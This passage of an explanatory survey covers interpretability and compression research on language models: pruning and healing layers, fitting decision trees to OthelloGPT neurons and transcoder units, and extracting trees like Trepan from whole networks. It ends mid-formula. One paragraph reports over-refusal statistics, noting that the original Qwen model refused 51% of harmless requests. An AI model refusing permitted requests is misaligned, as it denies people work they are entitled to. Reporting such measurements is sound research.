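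Other measures had no such plateau. After healing, the models' error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily as more layers were removed. Llama-2-70B also got worse immediately on GSM8K, which consists of school math problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. But it still did well on MMLU when it had to write out its reasoning before answering, so the length of the answers probably doesn't fully explain its decline on math.

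The choice of layers mattered less after healing. Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the layers just before the final one, without calculating any scores. The results were poor before healing, but afterwards they were nearly as good as those from the angular score.

Hinostroza and colleagues compared scoring methods on LLaMA-3-8B with a quarter of the model removed and no healing. The intact model averaged 70.0% on eight multiple-choice tests. When they chose layers separately for each test, using its training questions, the average was 67.5% with the accuracy score and 59.5% with the cosine score. When they used one shortened model for all eight tests, the averages were 65.0% and 60.1%. But the accuracy score did well only if the text used to choose the layers resembled the tests. When they chose layers by accuracy on C4, a collection of web text, the average fell to 50.2%.

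Hinostroza and colleagues then added healing and scaled the results so that 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score. With 25% of the layers gone, the accuracy method scored 60.5 and the cosine method 59.6, and removing layers at random did about as well. With 50% gone, the accuracy method scored 42.2, the cosine method 31.2 and random removal 20.5. These figures are slightly optimistic because they used the test questions to decide when to stop training. Still, if removing a random quarter of the layers works about as well after healing as removing a carefully chosen quarter, we can learn little about the particular layers removed from the healed model's success.

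### Abilities that multiple-choice tests miss

In Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, the Llama model that kept about 90% of its multiple-choice performance kept only 63.4% on tasks such as writing a solution to a math problem or a working computer program. These tasks take many correct steps in a row, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires the model to give the right option a higher probability than the others.

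To check whether better training would close the gap, they trained pruned models on the teachers' own solutions to the GSM8K training problems, adjusting every weight. These are close to the best conditions for distillation, since the transfer set closely matches the test.

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Best after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
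| Mistral | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

Part of the problem was basic arithmetic. One pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens, each laying six eggs a day, but gave the daily total as 364 instead of 192. To test arithmetic separately from writing, Shrestha and colleagues used problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Models that had lost a quarter of their layers averaged 29% on these problems, and training on the teachers' answers recovered only part of the loss.

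More training may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues also tested the 16-layer Minitron version of Llama 3.1 8B, which its makers had distilled on about 94 billion tokens. After additional training on answers from an unpruned model, it kept 49.2% of the original performance on GSM8K and 34.3% on a programming test. On the one-digit arithmetic problems, the original model got 58% right and the pruned one 13%, and the extra training did not fix this. The comparison is imperfect because Minitron lost twice as large a share of its layers as the other models and was trained differently. Its makers also report much better results after later stages of training that the public version lacks. They matched only output probabilities, although the advice when removing many layers is to match internal activations too.

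Removing only a few layers can also severely damage a small model. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed 2 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and measured six abilities, including structured output (producing data in a required format) and function calling (writing a correct request to another program, such as a calendar). The table gives the original scores and the percentage of each that the shortened model kept before and after healing.

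| Ability | Original score | Kept, no healing | Kept, 1 million tokens | Kept, 4.48 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | 0.32 | 6% | 149% | 133% |
| Function calling | 0.54 | 0% | 88% | 90% |
| Following instructions | 0.45 | 43% | 67% | 70% |
| Math | 0.47 | 7% | 38% | 58% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 0.83 | 75% | 104% | 102% |
| Knowledge | 0.32 | 76% | 115% | 115% |

Function calling and math also collapsed in the three other model families that Dhoka and colleagues tested. Despite the 76% for knowledge, the shortened Llama model did no better than chance on that test. The test used MMLU questions, on which guessing gives 0.25, and 76% of 0.32 is about 0.24.

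The figures above 100% show that healing can teach the student things the teacher did not do well. Dhoka and colleagues had the intact model write the training answers, but for most abilities they kept only answers that passed a check, such as correct solutions and validly formatted data. This filtering removes many of the teacher's mistakes, much as mixing true labels into the targets does, and probably explains why the student became better at structured output than its teacher.

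A combined score can also hide changes in the other direction. Dhoka and colleagues' safety score averages how often a model refuses unsafe requests and how often it complies with harmless ones. Two healed versions of the Qwen model kept 96% and 99% of the original model's safety score. The original refused 51% of harmless requests, the first healed version refused 59%, and the second refused 6%. The version with the slightly lower score was therefore much closer to the original on harmless requests.

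### Which layers are best to remove

The experiments so far used scores to choose which layers to remove, and a different choice might have preserved more. To test this, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, grouped neighboring layers into pairs in four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They evaluated the removal of every set of up to six pairs (four in the largest model), with and without a linear-map repair, for a total of about 53,000 pruned models.

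In each model, a few pairs were critical, in that removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. These were usually near the start. Among the other pairs, removing two that were close together did more damage than the two separate removals combined, and this extra damage shrank as the pairs got farther apart. One likely reason is that neighboring layers do overlapping work, so either can partly make up for the loss of the other. Researchers who delete one layer at a time could therefore conclude that neither layer matters when the network needs one of the two.

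As a result, the best set of layers to remove depended on the repair. Without one, removing four or more pairs worked best when they came from two or three separate places. With a linear map, it was usually best to remove one long run, sometimes with a second run elsewhere, because a single map can approximate the joint effect of neighboring layers. For example, the intact Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 13.7. With 12 of its 32 layers removed, the best unrepaired version had a perplexity of 84.2. Repairing that version lowered this to 44.1, but removing the set of layers that was best with repair gave 35.1.

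The best set of layers to remove also depended on what the researchers wanted to preserve. When they chose which layers to remove so that perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed low, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B scored between 24% and 28% on MMLU, close to guessing. Removing a quarter of the layers from deep in the same networks instead left MMLU scores of 67.1% and 68.4%. Calling a layer redundant therefore makes little sense without specifying the task, the repair and which other layers have been removed. However, Su and colleagues tested only one kind of repair and did not test open-ended writing.

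### What this shows about where a behavior is computed

The clearest evidence comes from deleting layers without retraining the network. If the network still performs a task, the deleted layer was not necessary for that task on the inputs tested. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) tests this on Mamba, a non-transformer language model that also keeps a running sum. The task was to complete sentences with the name of the person who receives something. Removing about half of the layers, one after another, had little effect on accuracy, but layers 0 and 39 were necessary. A researcher studying how the model picks the name therefore has far fewer layers to examine.

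A failure is harder to interpret. If a network can no longer multiply after losing layer 15, that layer may have done the multiplication. But it may instead have passed on something that a later layer uses, or its removal may have given later layers lists of numbers unlike any they received in training. Replacing the layer's contribution with its average over many inputs, rather than with zero, can reduce this last problem. Su and colleagues did this and still found that the effects of nearby deletions compound, so they attribute the compounding to the lost computation.

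Broad claims about what early and late layers do have not held up well. Gromov and colleagues suggested that early layers are important for storing knowledge and later ones matter more for reasoning, because removing many layers preserved accuracy on MMLU but not on GSM8K or HellaSwag. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B but used accuracy to choose which layers to remove, and the model still scored over 75% on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers. Much of the original decline on HellaSwag may therefore have come from removing the wrong layers. On GSM8K, their method could remove only two layers before performance fell noticeably. *Six Layers Less* found that the early half of Whisper's encoder was the easiest to remove, apart from the first two layers, which is nearly the opposite of the pattern in Gromov and colleagues' models.

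Findings about specific skills are more convincing than broader ones. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama, accuracy on one-digit arithmetic fell sharply if the layer was near the middle, and the same layers mattered for GSM8K. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of unmatched parentheses in its code. Most deletions hardly affected the summarizing of news articles. These results show that some layers matter much more than others for a specific skill, but they don't show how the network adds numbers or keeps track of parentheses.

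Healing weakens such conclusions. If an ability returns after healing, the remaining layers may have already had it and only needed to adjust to the missing layers, or they may have learned it again in a different way. Gromov and colleagues favor the first explanation because two different ways of choosing layers gave similar results after a small amount of training. The structured output scores in Dhoka and colleagues' experiment show that the remaining layers can also learn something new, even with only a million tokens. A healed model is good evidence that a shorter network can do the task, but not that the teacher does it the same way.

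Removing layers also does little to make a network readable. The 16-layer Minitron model still has 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer, or about 229,000 in all.

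## Fitting decision trees to parts of the network

Some researchers leave the network intact and describe one part of it at a time, so that a person can read each description. A single MLP neuron is a convenient part to start with because a student has much less to reproduce in its activation than in the whole network's output.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a part of the network, such as one neuron.
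2. Run the network on many inputs and record the neuron's activation on each.
3. Describe every input with features that have names.
4. Fit a decision tree that predicts the activation from the features.
5. Find the paths through the tree that end in high activations and write them out as rules.
6. Put the tree's output back into the network in place of the neuron's, and check whether the network still behaves as before.

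The neuron is the teacher, and its recorded activations are the targets. The neuron receives numbers from the layers before it, while the tree uses features of the original input. A tree for a neuron in the sixth layer therefore summarizes the combined effect of that neuron and everything before it, and doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the features.

### A network that plays Othello

Much of this work uses OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. OthelloGPT learned from lists of random legal moves, without access to the board or the rules, and over 99% of its predictions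 are legal.

A board game suits the method because people already know which features matter, but how those features are described still makes a difference. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that researchers first tried to predict the color of each square from a weighted sum of the network's activations, and got more than 20% of squares wrong. Later researchers labeled the discs "mine" or "theirs", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, and got over 99% right from the end of layer 4 onward (counting from 0). A tree given only black and white as features would need extra tests to establish whose turn it was.

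Singh and colleagues gave their trees 320 yes-or-no features. Of these, 192 record whether each of the 64 squares is "mine", "theirs" or "empty", 64 record which square the last player chose, and 64 record which squares changed color on that move. They fitted a tree to every MLP neuron using positions from 6,000 games, with at most four tests on any path and at least 50 examples in every leaf. In a trial with trees that predicted only whether a neuron was on or off, using five times as many games brought only marginal gains.

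Suppose a neuron activates when a move to square C0 would trap a disc on D1. (The rows run from 0 to 7, so C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal.) Its tree might look like this, with the average activation at each leaf:

- Is C0 empty?
  - If no: 0.0.
  - If yes: is D1 theirs?
    - If no: 0.1.
    - If yes: is E2 mine? The leaf for yes has 2.4 and the leaf for no has 0.1.

Only one path ends in a high activation, so the neuron's rule is "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". If the neuron also responded to a second pattern, the tree would have another path to a high leaf, and the description would be two such statements joined by OR. An OR of ANDs is called disjunctive normal form. To decide which leaves count as high, Singh and colleagues split them into two groups so that the values within each group vary as little as possible. They also simplify the wording, so that "E2 is not theirs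 AND E2 is not empty" becomes "E2 is mine".

Singh and colleagues also used these descriptions of every neuron to build a tool that takes a pattern on the board and returns the neurons whose rules the pattern satisfies.

### How well the trees fit

Singh and colleagues measured the fit with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(a − t)² / Σ(a − m)²,

where a is the neuron's activation on a position, t is the tree's prediction and m is the neuron's average activation. If a neuron's activations on four positions are 0, 0, 2 and 4, the average is 1.5 and the lower sum is 11. A tree that predicts 0, 0, 3 and 3 has squared errors adding up to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/11, or 0.82. This tree gets the pattern of on and off right but misses how strongly the neuron activates.

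In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) had an R² above 0.7. This cutoff is fairly lenient, since a tree at 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained. Neurons above the cutoff were most common in layers 5 and 6, where earlier research had found that the network computes which moves are legal.

Two simpler kinds of student did worse. One was lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Like any linear model, it can't represent conditions that matter only in combination. If each of the three conditions for C0 has a weight of 0.8, the model correctly predicts 2.4 when all three hold, but it also predicts 1.6 when only two do, although the neuron is then nearly off. The other was RIPPER, an older algorithm that learns rule lists. It predicts only on or off, so Singh and colleagues compared it with trees that do the same, counting a neuron as on when its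 activation exceeded 10% of its maximum.

A tree can predict a neuron well while relying on features the neuron doesn't use, if those features tend to occur together with the ones it does use. To check for this, Singh and colleagues used each neuron's input weights to identify the squares it responds to, and compared these with the squares in the tree. For example, if the weights point to four squares and the tree uses three of them plus one other, the tree includes 3 of the neuron's 4 squares, and the overlap is 3 of the 5 squares that appear in either set. Trees did better than lasso and RIPPER on both measures.

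A tree limited to four tests per path cannot capture some neurons. For example, a move to C0 that traps three discs requires C0 to be empty, D1, E2 and F3 to hold the opponent's discs, and G4 to hold the player's own. No path in the tree can check all five conditions.

Even a perfect tree describes only when a neuron activates, not what the activation does to the rest of the network. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons whose trees best matched the event "G2 changed color". Two of them add the information that G2 is now "theirs" to the running list of numbers, as one might expect. The other two have different effects related to G2.

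### Putting the trees back into the network

The most direct test of a description is to substitute it for the part of the network it describes and run the network. Singh and colleagues took the neurons with an R² above 0.7 and replaced their activations with the trees' predictions, first in the early layers and then in the late ones. They left out layer 7, which seems to clean up the final output. They report that the accuracy of the predicted moves stayed high and the output probabilities changed little.

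To check whether the network relied on those neurons, Singh and colleagues also switched them off, or fixed each at its average activation. Performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6, so the trees must preserve much of the information in these neurons that the network uses. However, the test covered only neurons that the trees already fitted well. More than half of layer 5 kept its original activations, so the result falls well short of rewriting the layer as rules.

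In their second test, they checked whether each neuron matters for its own pattern in particular. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, they picked two patterns that make the move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They chose one of the two patterns at random, found the neurons whose trees respond to it, and set those neurons to zero. If the trees are right, the network should become less likely to predict the move when that pattern makes it legal, and be much less affected when the other pattern, the control, makes it legal. They took positions from 500 games and used only those with one of the two patterns present.

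| Effect of switching the neurons off | All 60 squares: target | All 60 squares: control | 48 outer squares: target | 48 outer squares: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Average drop in its probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share falling below 10% of original probability | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Share falling below 5% | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.239 | 0.040 |
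| Share falling below 1% | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

The effect is stronger for the target pattern on every measure, which is good evidence that the trees pick out something real. Its size depends heavily on which squares are included and which measure is used. The abstract mentions a degradation 5 to 10 times stronger than in the control, which matches the last two rows for the 48 outer squares, where the ratios are about 6 and 10. Over all 60 squares, the same ratios are about 3 and 4. For both sets of squares, the average drop in probability is only about twice as large as in the control. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares around the center after seeing poor results there. They suggest that those squares share more of their neurons, which is plausible, but the figures for all 60 squares are the safer summary.

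The effect is also incomplete, since even on the outer squares the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability about two thirds of the time. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that the network also finds the move in ways their trees miss.

They did not rely on the share of legal predictions because such changes hardly affect it. OthelloGPT gives all legal moves about the same probability and illegal ones almost none, so a legal move has to lose nearly all its probability before an illegal one overtakes it. In one position, switching off the neurons lowered the logit of D1 from 8.56 to 4.05. This cuts D1's odds by a factor of about 90 relative to any move whose logit stays the same, but the prediction still counted as correct because the illegal moves had logits of about 2.19.

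### Many local rules

Singh and colleagues were following up an earlier idea about how OthelloGPT works. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the network works out the board by adding up many independent rules, each covering a small area. Their main example is neuron 421 in layer 1, which follows this rule:

If the last move was A4, AND B4 is occupied, AND C4 is occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs".

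The rule makes sense when the opponent has just played A4 and already had a disc on D4, because any discs of mine on B4 and C4 are trapped and change color. But the rule doesn't check D4. If D4 is empty, the move traps nothing along that row, and the rule pushes the network toward the wrong color for any discs of mine on B4 and C4. When this happened, the network took longer to settle on the right colors, but later layers corrected the mistake. The rule is therefore a heuristic, a shortcut that is usually right.

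A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, argues that the network applies this rule in all games, but only hypothesizes that the rest of the board works the same way. The evidence for how the network gets from the board to legal moves was broader. For about 75% of the game's 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, a neuron in layers 4 to 6 detected the pattern almost perfectly, usually along with other patterns for the same move. Still, Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also uses one compact algorithm.

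Jim Maar tested the hypothesis on the flipping of discs and got a negative result. His rules had a standard form, such as "one of my discs lies between the new disc and their disc on C2, along this diagonal". For each rule, he looked for neurons whose average activation was clearly higher when the rule held. He then fixed all the other neurons in a layer at their average activations, to see whether the matching neurons could flip the right discs by themselves. In most layers they did no better than when he fixed every neuron. They did better only in the later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that he was leaving much of the layer unfixed.

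Maar called this only mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out readable rules, because he tried just one family of rules and could not exclude a bug. His result also doesn't directly contradict the replacement test, because Singh and colleagues kept the neurons without good trees running, whereas Maar switched off everything his rules didn't cover, which is a much harder test. Their best results also concern legal moves, while his concern flipping. Together, the experiments suggest that many neurons follow rules, but that the rules found so far are not enough to run the network.

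Some of the network's computation happens in attention rather than in MLP neurons. Maar found that attention copies the color of each disc from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. A formula based on this idea matched about 82% of the colors that the attention stage wrote. A tree fitted to a single neuron can't represent this weighted average over past moves.

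### Trees that use the network's own activations

The trees fitted to OthelloGPT test named features and predict activations. The trees in *YASENN* (Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2018) instead test activations and predict the network's final logits. The method fits one tree to the raw input and one to each layer except the last.

The trees are linked by boosting, so each one is fitted only to the error left by the trees before it. Suppose the network's logit for an input is 3.0 and the average logit over all inputs is 1.0. The first tree is fitted to the difference, 2.0. If it adds 0.5, the second tree is fitted to the remaining 1.5, and so on. Zharov and colleagues considered a single tree with access to all the activations but expected it to use only those of the last layers, which are closest to the output and hardest to interpret.

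Each input ends up in one leaf of every tree, and the list of these leaves is the input's code. The network processes inputs with the same code in a similar way. A reader still can't interpret the codes, because the trees' tests compare activations that have no names. Zharov and colleagues therefore fit a second simple model, called an inspector, that uses the inputs' ordinary features to tell those with one code from all the others.

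They tried this on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Three small trees with 2, 2 and 4 leaves gave 16 codes. In two of the groups, the trees put the probability of a positive review close to 1. The inspector for one group relied mainly on words of praise, and the inspector for the other on the absence of negative words. In both groups, the absence of "bad" counted most. The network may therefore be classifying some reviews as positive only because they contain no complaints.

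However, the conclusion depends on two models in a row. The inspector shows which words set a group apart, but the network might be responding to something else that correlates with those words. To guard against errors in the first stage, Zharov and colleagues sensibly recommend finding the inputs on which the trees depart furthest from the network, such as the worst 5%, and not explaining those. They also point out that the number of possible codes multiplies with every tree, so a deep network could have far too many to inspect.

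Neural-backed decision trees turn a network's final layer into a tree and keep the rest of the network. The final layer has one list of weights for each answer, and *NBDT* (2020) uses these weights to arrange the answers in a hierarchy. An early test might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one might separate cats from dogs. Each test is a weighted sum of the activations the rest of the network produces.

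An ordinary tree fitted to these activations lost up to 11% in accuracy, partly because it can't recover from an early mistake. NBDT avoids this by using a soft decision tree, which multiplies the probabilities along each path. Suppose the first test gives "animal" 0.55 and "vehicle" 0.45, the second splits animals evenly between cat and dog, and the third gives truck a probability of 0.9 among vehicles. Cat and dog each get 0.275 and truck gets 0.405, so NBDT predicts truck. An ordinary tree would have taken the animal branch at the first test and missed truck.

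NBDT also trains the network further so that its activations suit the hierarchy. This helps accuracy, but the tree then describes the changed network and is weaker evidence about the original. *Neural net / decision tree hybrids* points out the more basic limit that only the last layer becomes interpretable and a large black box remains. A reader can follow the choice between animal and vehicle but not how the network turned an image into the activations used to make that choice.

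### When neurons have no simple rule

Most neurons in language models activate in unrelated contexts, so there may be no short rule that describes when a given neuron activates. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features.

One remedy is to train a substitute for the MLP and describe the substitute's units instead. The substitute, called a transcoder, is a much wider MLP in which only a few units are active at a time. It receives the same list of numbers as the original MLP and learns to produce the same output, so training it is distillation applied to one part of a layer. The version used by Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, computes

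f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

x is the list that enters the MLP, and W₁ and b₁ give each unit a score. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ turns the remaining scores into an output list. The W_skip term is a shortcut that sends a weighted copy of the input straight to the output, and b₂ is a constant. The transcoder has 32,768 units, so about one in a thousand is active on any token. The shortcut improves the match, but whatever passes through it bypasses the units that researchers are trying to describe.

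A sparse autoencoder is a related tool that is trained to reproduce the activations it takes as input. It can show which features are present at a given point in the network, whereas a transcoder is meant to show how the MLP turns one set of features into another.

Transcoders can give shorter descriptions than neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda ranked the units of a transcoder for layer 10 of a language model by how much their activations varied on one task. They kept only the top few and switched off the rest, then did the same with the layer's original neurons. A handful of transcoder units recovered most of the model's performance, while matching that result took many more neurons. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th transcoder unit, which raised the scores of all tokens equally. Even the complete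 transcoder did not fully match the original.

A wide, sparse substitute can still have neurons that are hard to interpret. In an early experiment on a two-layer model trained on children's stories, the substitute had four times as many neurons as the MLP it replaced. About 29% of its neurons were near copies of the original neurons and just as hard to interpret. The rest were easier to understand, but most of the substitute's match to the original came from the copies. A stronger penalty on activity reduced the copying in another researcher's models.

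A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output through a different calculation. Suppose an MLP responds to the word "not", and in the training text "not" nearly always comes with a negative tone. A transcoder could respond to the tone instead and match the MLP almost perfectly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy called Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty when small changes to the input affect the MLP's and transcoder's outputs differently. A small change to the signal for "not" alone would alter the MLP's output but not the transcoder's, so the transcoder would incur the penalty. This brings the two calculations closer together, but it still compares them only near the inputs used in training.

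### Trees for the units of a transcoder

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at UCLA, combines transcoders with decision trees. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on Othello with a 6-by-6 board, fitted a transcoder with 8,192 units to each layer, and fitted a tree to every transcoder unit that was active often enough. The trees could use about 700 features, including the last six moves and the number of legal moves, and had up to ten tests per path.

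The trees predict whether a unit is on or off, and Zhang scores them with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is the share of the tree's "on" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the unit's "on" positions that the tree predicts correctly. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when precision and recall are both high.

| Layer | Units tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | Average number of units active at once |
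|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 13.6 |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 10.3 |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 19.2 |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 29.9 |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 227.9 |

Many of the rules in layer 0 are simple. One unit is on until someone plays square 22 or 27, and its tree predicts this without error. A unit in layer 1 is on near the end of the game, when the board has at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves. By layer 5, most of the trees that score above 0.90 are too deep for Zhang to consider understandable.

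To see why the trees fail on some units, Zhang also fitted random forests. In about 71% of units a single tree scored above 0.90, and in 13% only the forest did. In another 13% neither did, which suggests that the list of features lacks something those units respond to. Improving the fit there would require someone to identify the missing feature, since bigger trees would not help.

The percentages in the table look better than they should in some respects. Layer 0 has 543 units that are ever active, but more than half were active too rarely for Zhang to test. The 150 units with near-perfect trees are 58% of those tested but only 28% of all active units. Zhang also trained the trees on equal numbers of active and inactive positions, and if the test positions were balanced in the same way, F1 is too high for rarely active units. For example, if a unit is active in 1% of positions, and its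 tree identifies all of these but also wrongly predicts activity in 1% of the others, its F1 is 0.995 on a balanced sample. It would be about 0.67 in real games, because half of the tree's predictions of activity would be wrong.

Zhang argues that transcoders remove a limit on Singh and colleagues' results, since their trees reached an R² of about 0.8 and some of Zhang's reached an F1 above 0.99. The two scores aren't comparable, because R² measures how well a tree predicts the strength of an activation, which is harder than predicting whether it is on or off. Zhang's trees were also deeper and had more than twice as many features on a smaller board. The best layers also differed, with Singh and colleagues having most success in layers 5 and 6 of eight and Zhang's rules fitting best at the very beginning of the network.

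Another problem is that Zhang trained the transcoders to predict the next move in the recorded games, with a penalty on the number of active units, and not to match the output of the original MLP. This is like training a student of a whole network on true labels instead of the network's predictions. With a transcoder in place, between 99.3% and 99.6% of the network's predictions were legal, compared with 99.62% for the original, which Zhang takes as a sign that the transcoders are faithful to the network. But a transcoder could keep the moves legal while doing something different from the layer it replaced.

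The experiments in which Zhang changed single units have the same limit. In one position, the last move was to square 32. Zhang swapped the activations of two units in layer 0, one for "the move is 32" and one for "the move is 18". The probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. The rules for these two units are evidently right about the network with the transcoder installed. All six experiments used positions from a single game.

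### Written explanations in place of rules

Ordinary text has no equivalent of the list of squares on a board, so researchers often describe a transcoder's units in words. A language model reads passages in which a unit is active and writes a one-sentence explanation. Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, tested whether these explanations are good enough to run part of a network.

Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder for the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and collected an explanation for each of its units. They gave the explanations and a passage of text to a second language model, Llama 3 8B, which estimated how active each unit should be on the last token, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then replaced the transcoder's real activations with these estimates and measured how well Pythia predicted the next token. Testing 10,000 passages took about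 327 million estimates.

The results were hardly better than deleting the MLP's output. With the transcoder's real activations, Pythia performed about as well as an earlier checkpoint that had seen 25% of the training data. With every activation estimated from an explanation, it matched a checkpoint that had seen only 10–15%, and setting the output to zero had a similar effect. Without the zero-output comparison, readers could have mistaken Pythia's remaining ability for evidence that the explanations worked.

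These figures also depend on a correction to Llama's raw estimates, which were far too high. Paulo and Belrose rescaled them so that each unit was active about as often, and as strongly, as it really is. Without this step, the rewritten model performed as if it had barely been trained. When they used the measured distribution of activations for the rescaling, the rewritten model did beat deletion. They expect that more data for the correction would help in general, but they lacked the resources to check.

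The main problem was false alarms. Only 32 of the 32,768 units should be active on any token. Even if Llama correctly recognized 99% of the inactive units, it would switch on more than 300 by mistake, ten times as many as should be active. It recognized about 80%, producing roughly 6,500 false alarms per token. The rescaling removes most of these but also switches off many units that should be on. An explanation such as "words about money" can fit every passage where a unit is active and also thousands where it isn't. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explaining model pairs of very similar units, so that it has to state what distinguishes them.

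## Fitting one simple model to the whole network

A student fitted to the whole network has to reproduce the full mapping from input to output, with none of the network's own layers left to compensate for its errors. The advantages are that the reader has one model to study instead of thousands of separate descriptions, and that fitting it requires only black-box access to the network. The student is usually a decision tree, either ordinary or soft, or an additive model.

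### Growing a tree by querying the network

Trepan, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, begins with the network's answers on its own training examples and a tree that consists of a single leaf. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick the leaf where another test could raise fidelity the most.
2. Gather at least 1,000 inputs that reach this leaf. If the training data contain too few, invent more and run the network on them.
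3. Find the test that best separates these inputs by the network's answer.
4. Replace the leaf with this test and two new leaves.
5. Query the network again to decide whether each new leaf needs splitting.

The algorithm stops when no leaf needs splitting or the tree reaches its size limit. To pick a leaf in the first step, Trepan computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at leaf n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them. This leaf scores 0.04. Another leaf gets only 10% of inputs, but the tree agrees with the network on just half of them, so it scores 0.05 and Trepan splits it first. Most tree algorithms finish one branch before they start the next. With a limit of 15 tests, Trepan's order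 makes sure that the tests go where the disagreement is.

The invented inputs must satisfy every test on the path to the leaf. Trepan draws each feature's value separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data, so some inputs may combine values that never occur together. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test examples, so these inputs can make the tree worse but can't inflate its fidelity score.

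Trepan can also use m-of-n tests, which check whether at least m out of n conditions hold. For a loan, the test might be "at least two of these: income over 30,000, savings over 10,000, no missed payments". An ordinary tree, with one condition per test, needs five tests to express the same rule. To build an m-of-n test, Trepan starts with the best single condition and keeps adding others as long as they improve how well the test separates the classes.

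Trepan does not split a leaf if it estimates with 95% confidence that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs that reach that leaf. The table shows the results on all four of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, with tree sizes averaged over repeated runs.

| Task | Examples | Features | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Tests | Conditions in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
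| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 57 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 64 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Voting records | 435 | 15 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

Trepan's trees are small enough to read. On protein-coding DNA, the standard algorithm C4.5, trained on the true labels, needed 155 tests on average and was still slightly less accurate (90.3%) than Trepan. But on both DNA tasks, Trepan's tree disagrees with the network more often than the network disagrees with the true labels, so the fidelity results are more mixed than they look.

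The teachers were also small, with at most one hidden layer of no more than 40 neurons. A network with 64 inputs and 40 hidden neurons has about 2,600 weights.

### Sampling new inputs along each path

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, also invent inputs for each node, but they draw them from a more careful model of the data. Their aim is to prevent overfitting, in which the lower tests, chosen from very few real examples, reflect accidents of the sample. The algorithm works as follows:

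1. Fit a distribution to the training inputs. Bastani and colleagues use a mixture of several bell curves, each covering one cluster of the data.
2. At each node, collect the limits that the tests above it impose. However long the path, these reduce to at most one lower and one upper limit per feature, such as an income between 20,000 and 30,000.
3. Draw new inputs from the part of the distribution within those limits.
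4. Run the teacher on the new inputs and choose the test that best separates its answers.

In the third step, the algorithm picks one of the bell curves, favoring those with more of their area inside the limits, and then draws each feature from the permitted part of that curve. Drawing inputs at random and discarding those outside the limits would waste most of them deep in the tree. The features are independent within one bell curve, but the mixture can still represent a group of young applicants with short careers and another of older applicants with long ones. Trepan draws every feature separately, which would mix the two groups.

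To compare tests in the fourth step, Bastani and colleagues suggest the Gini impurity,

1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²,

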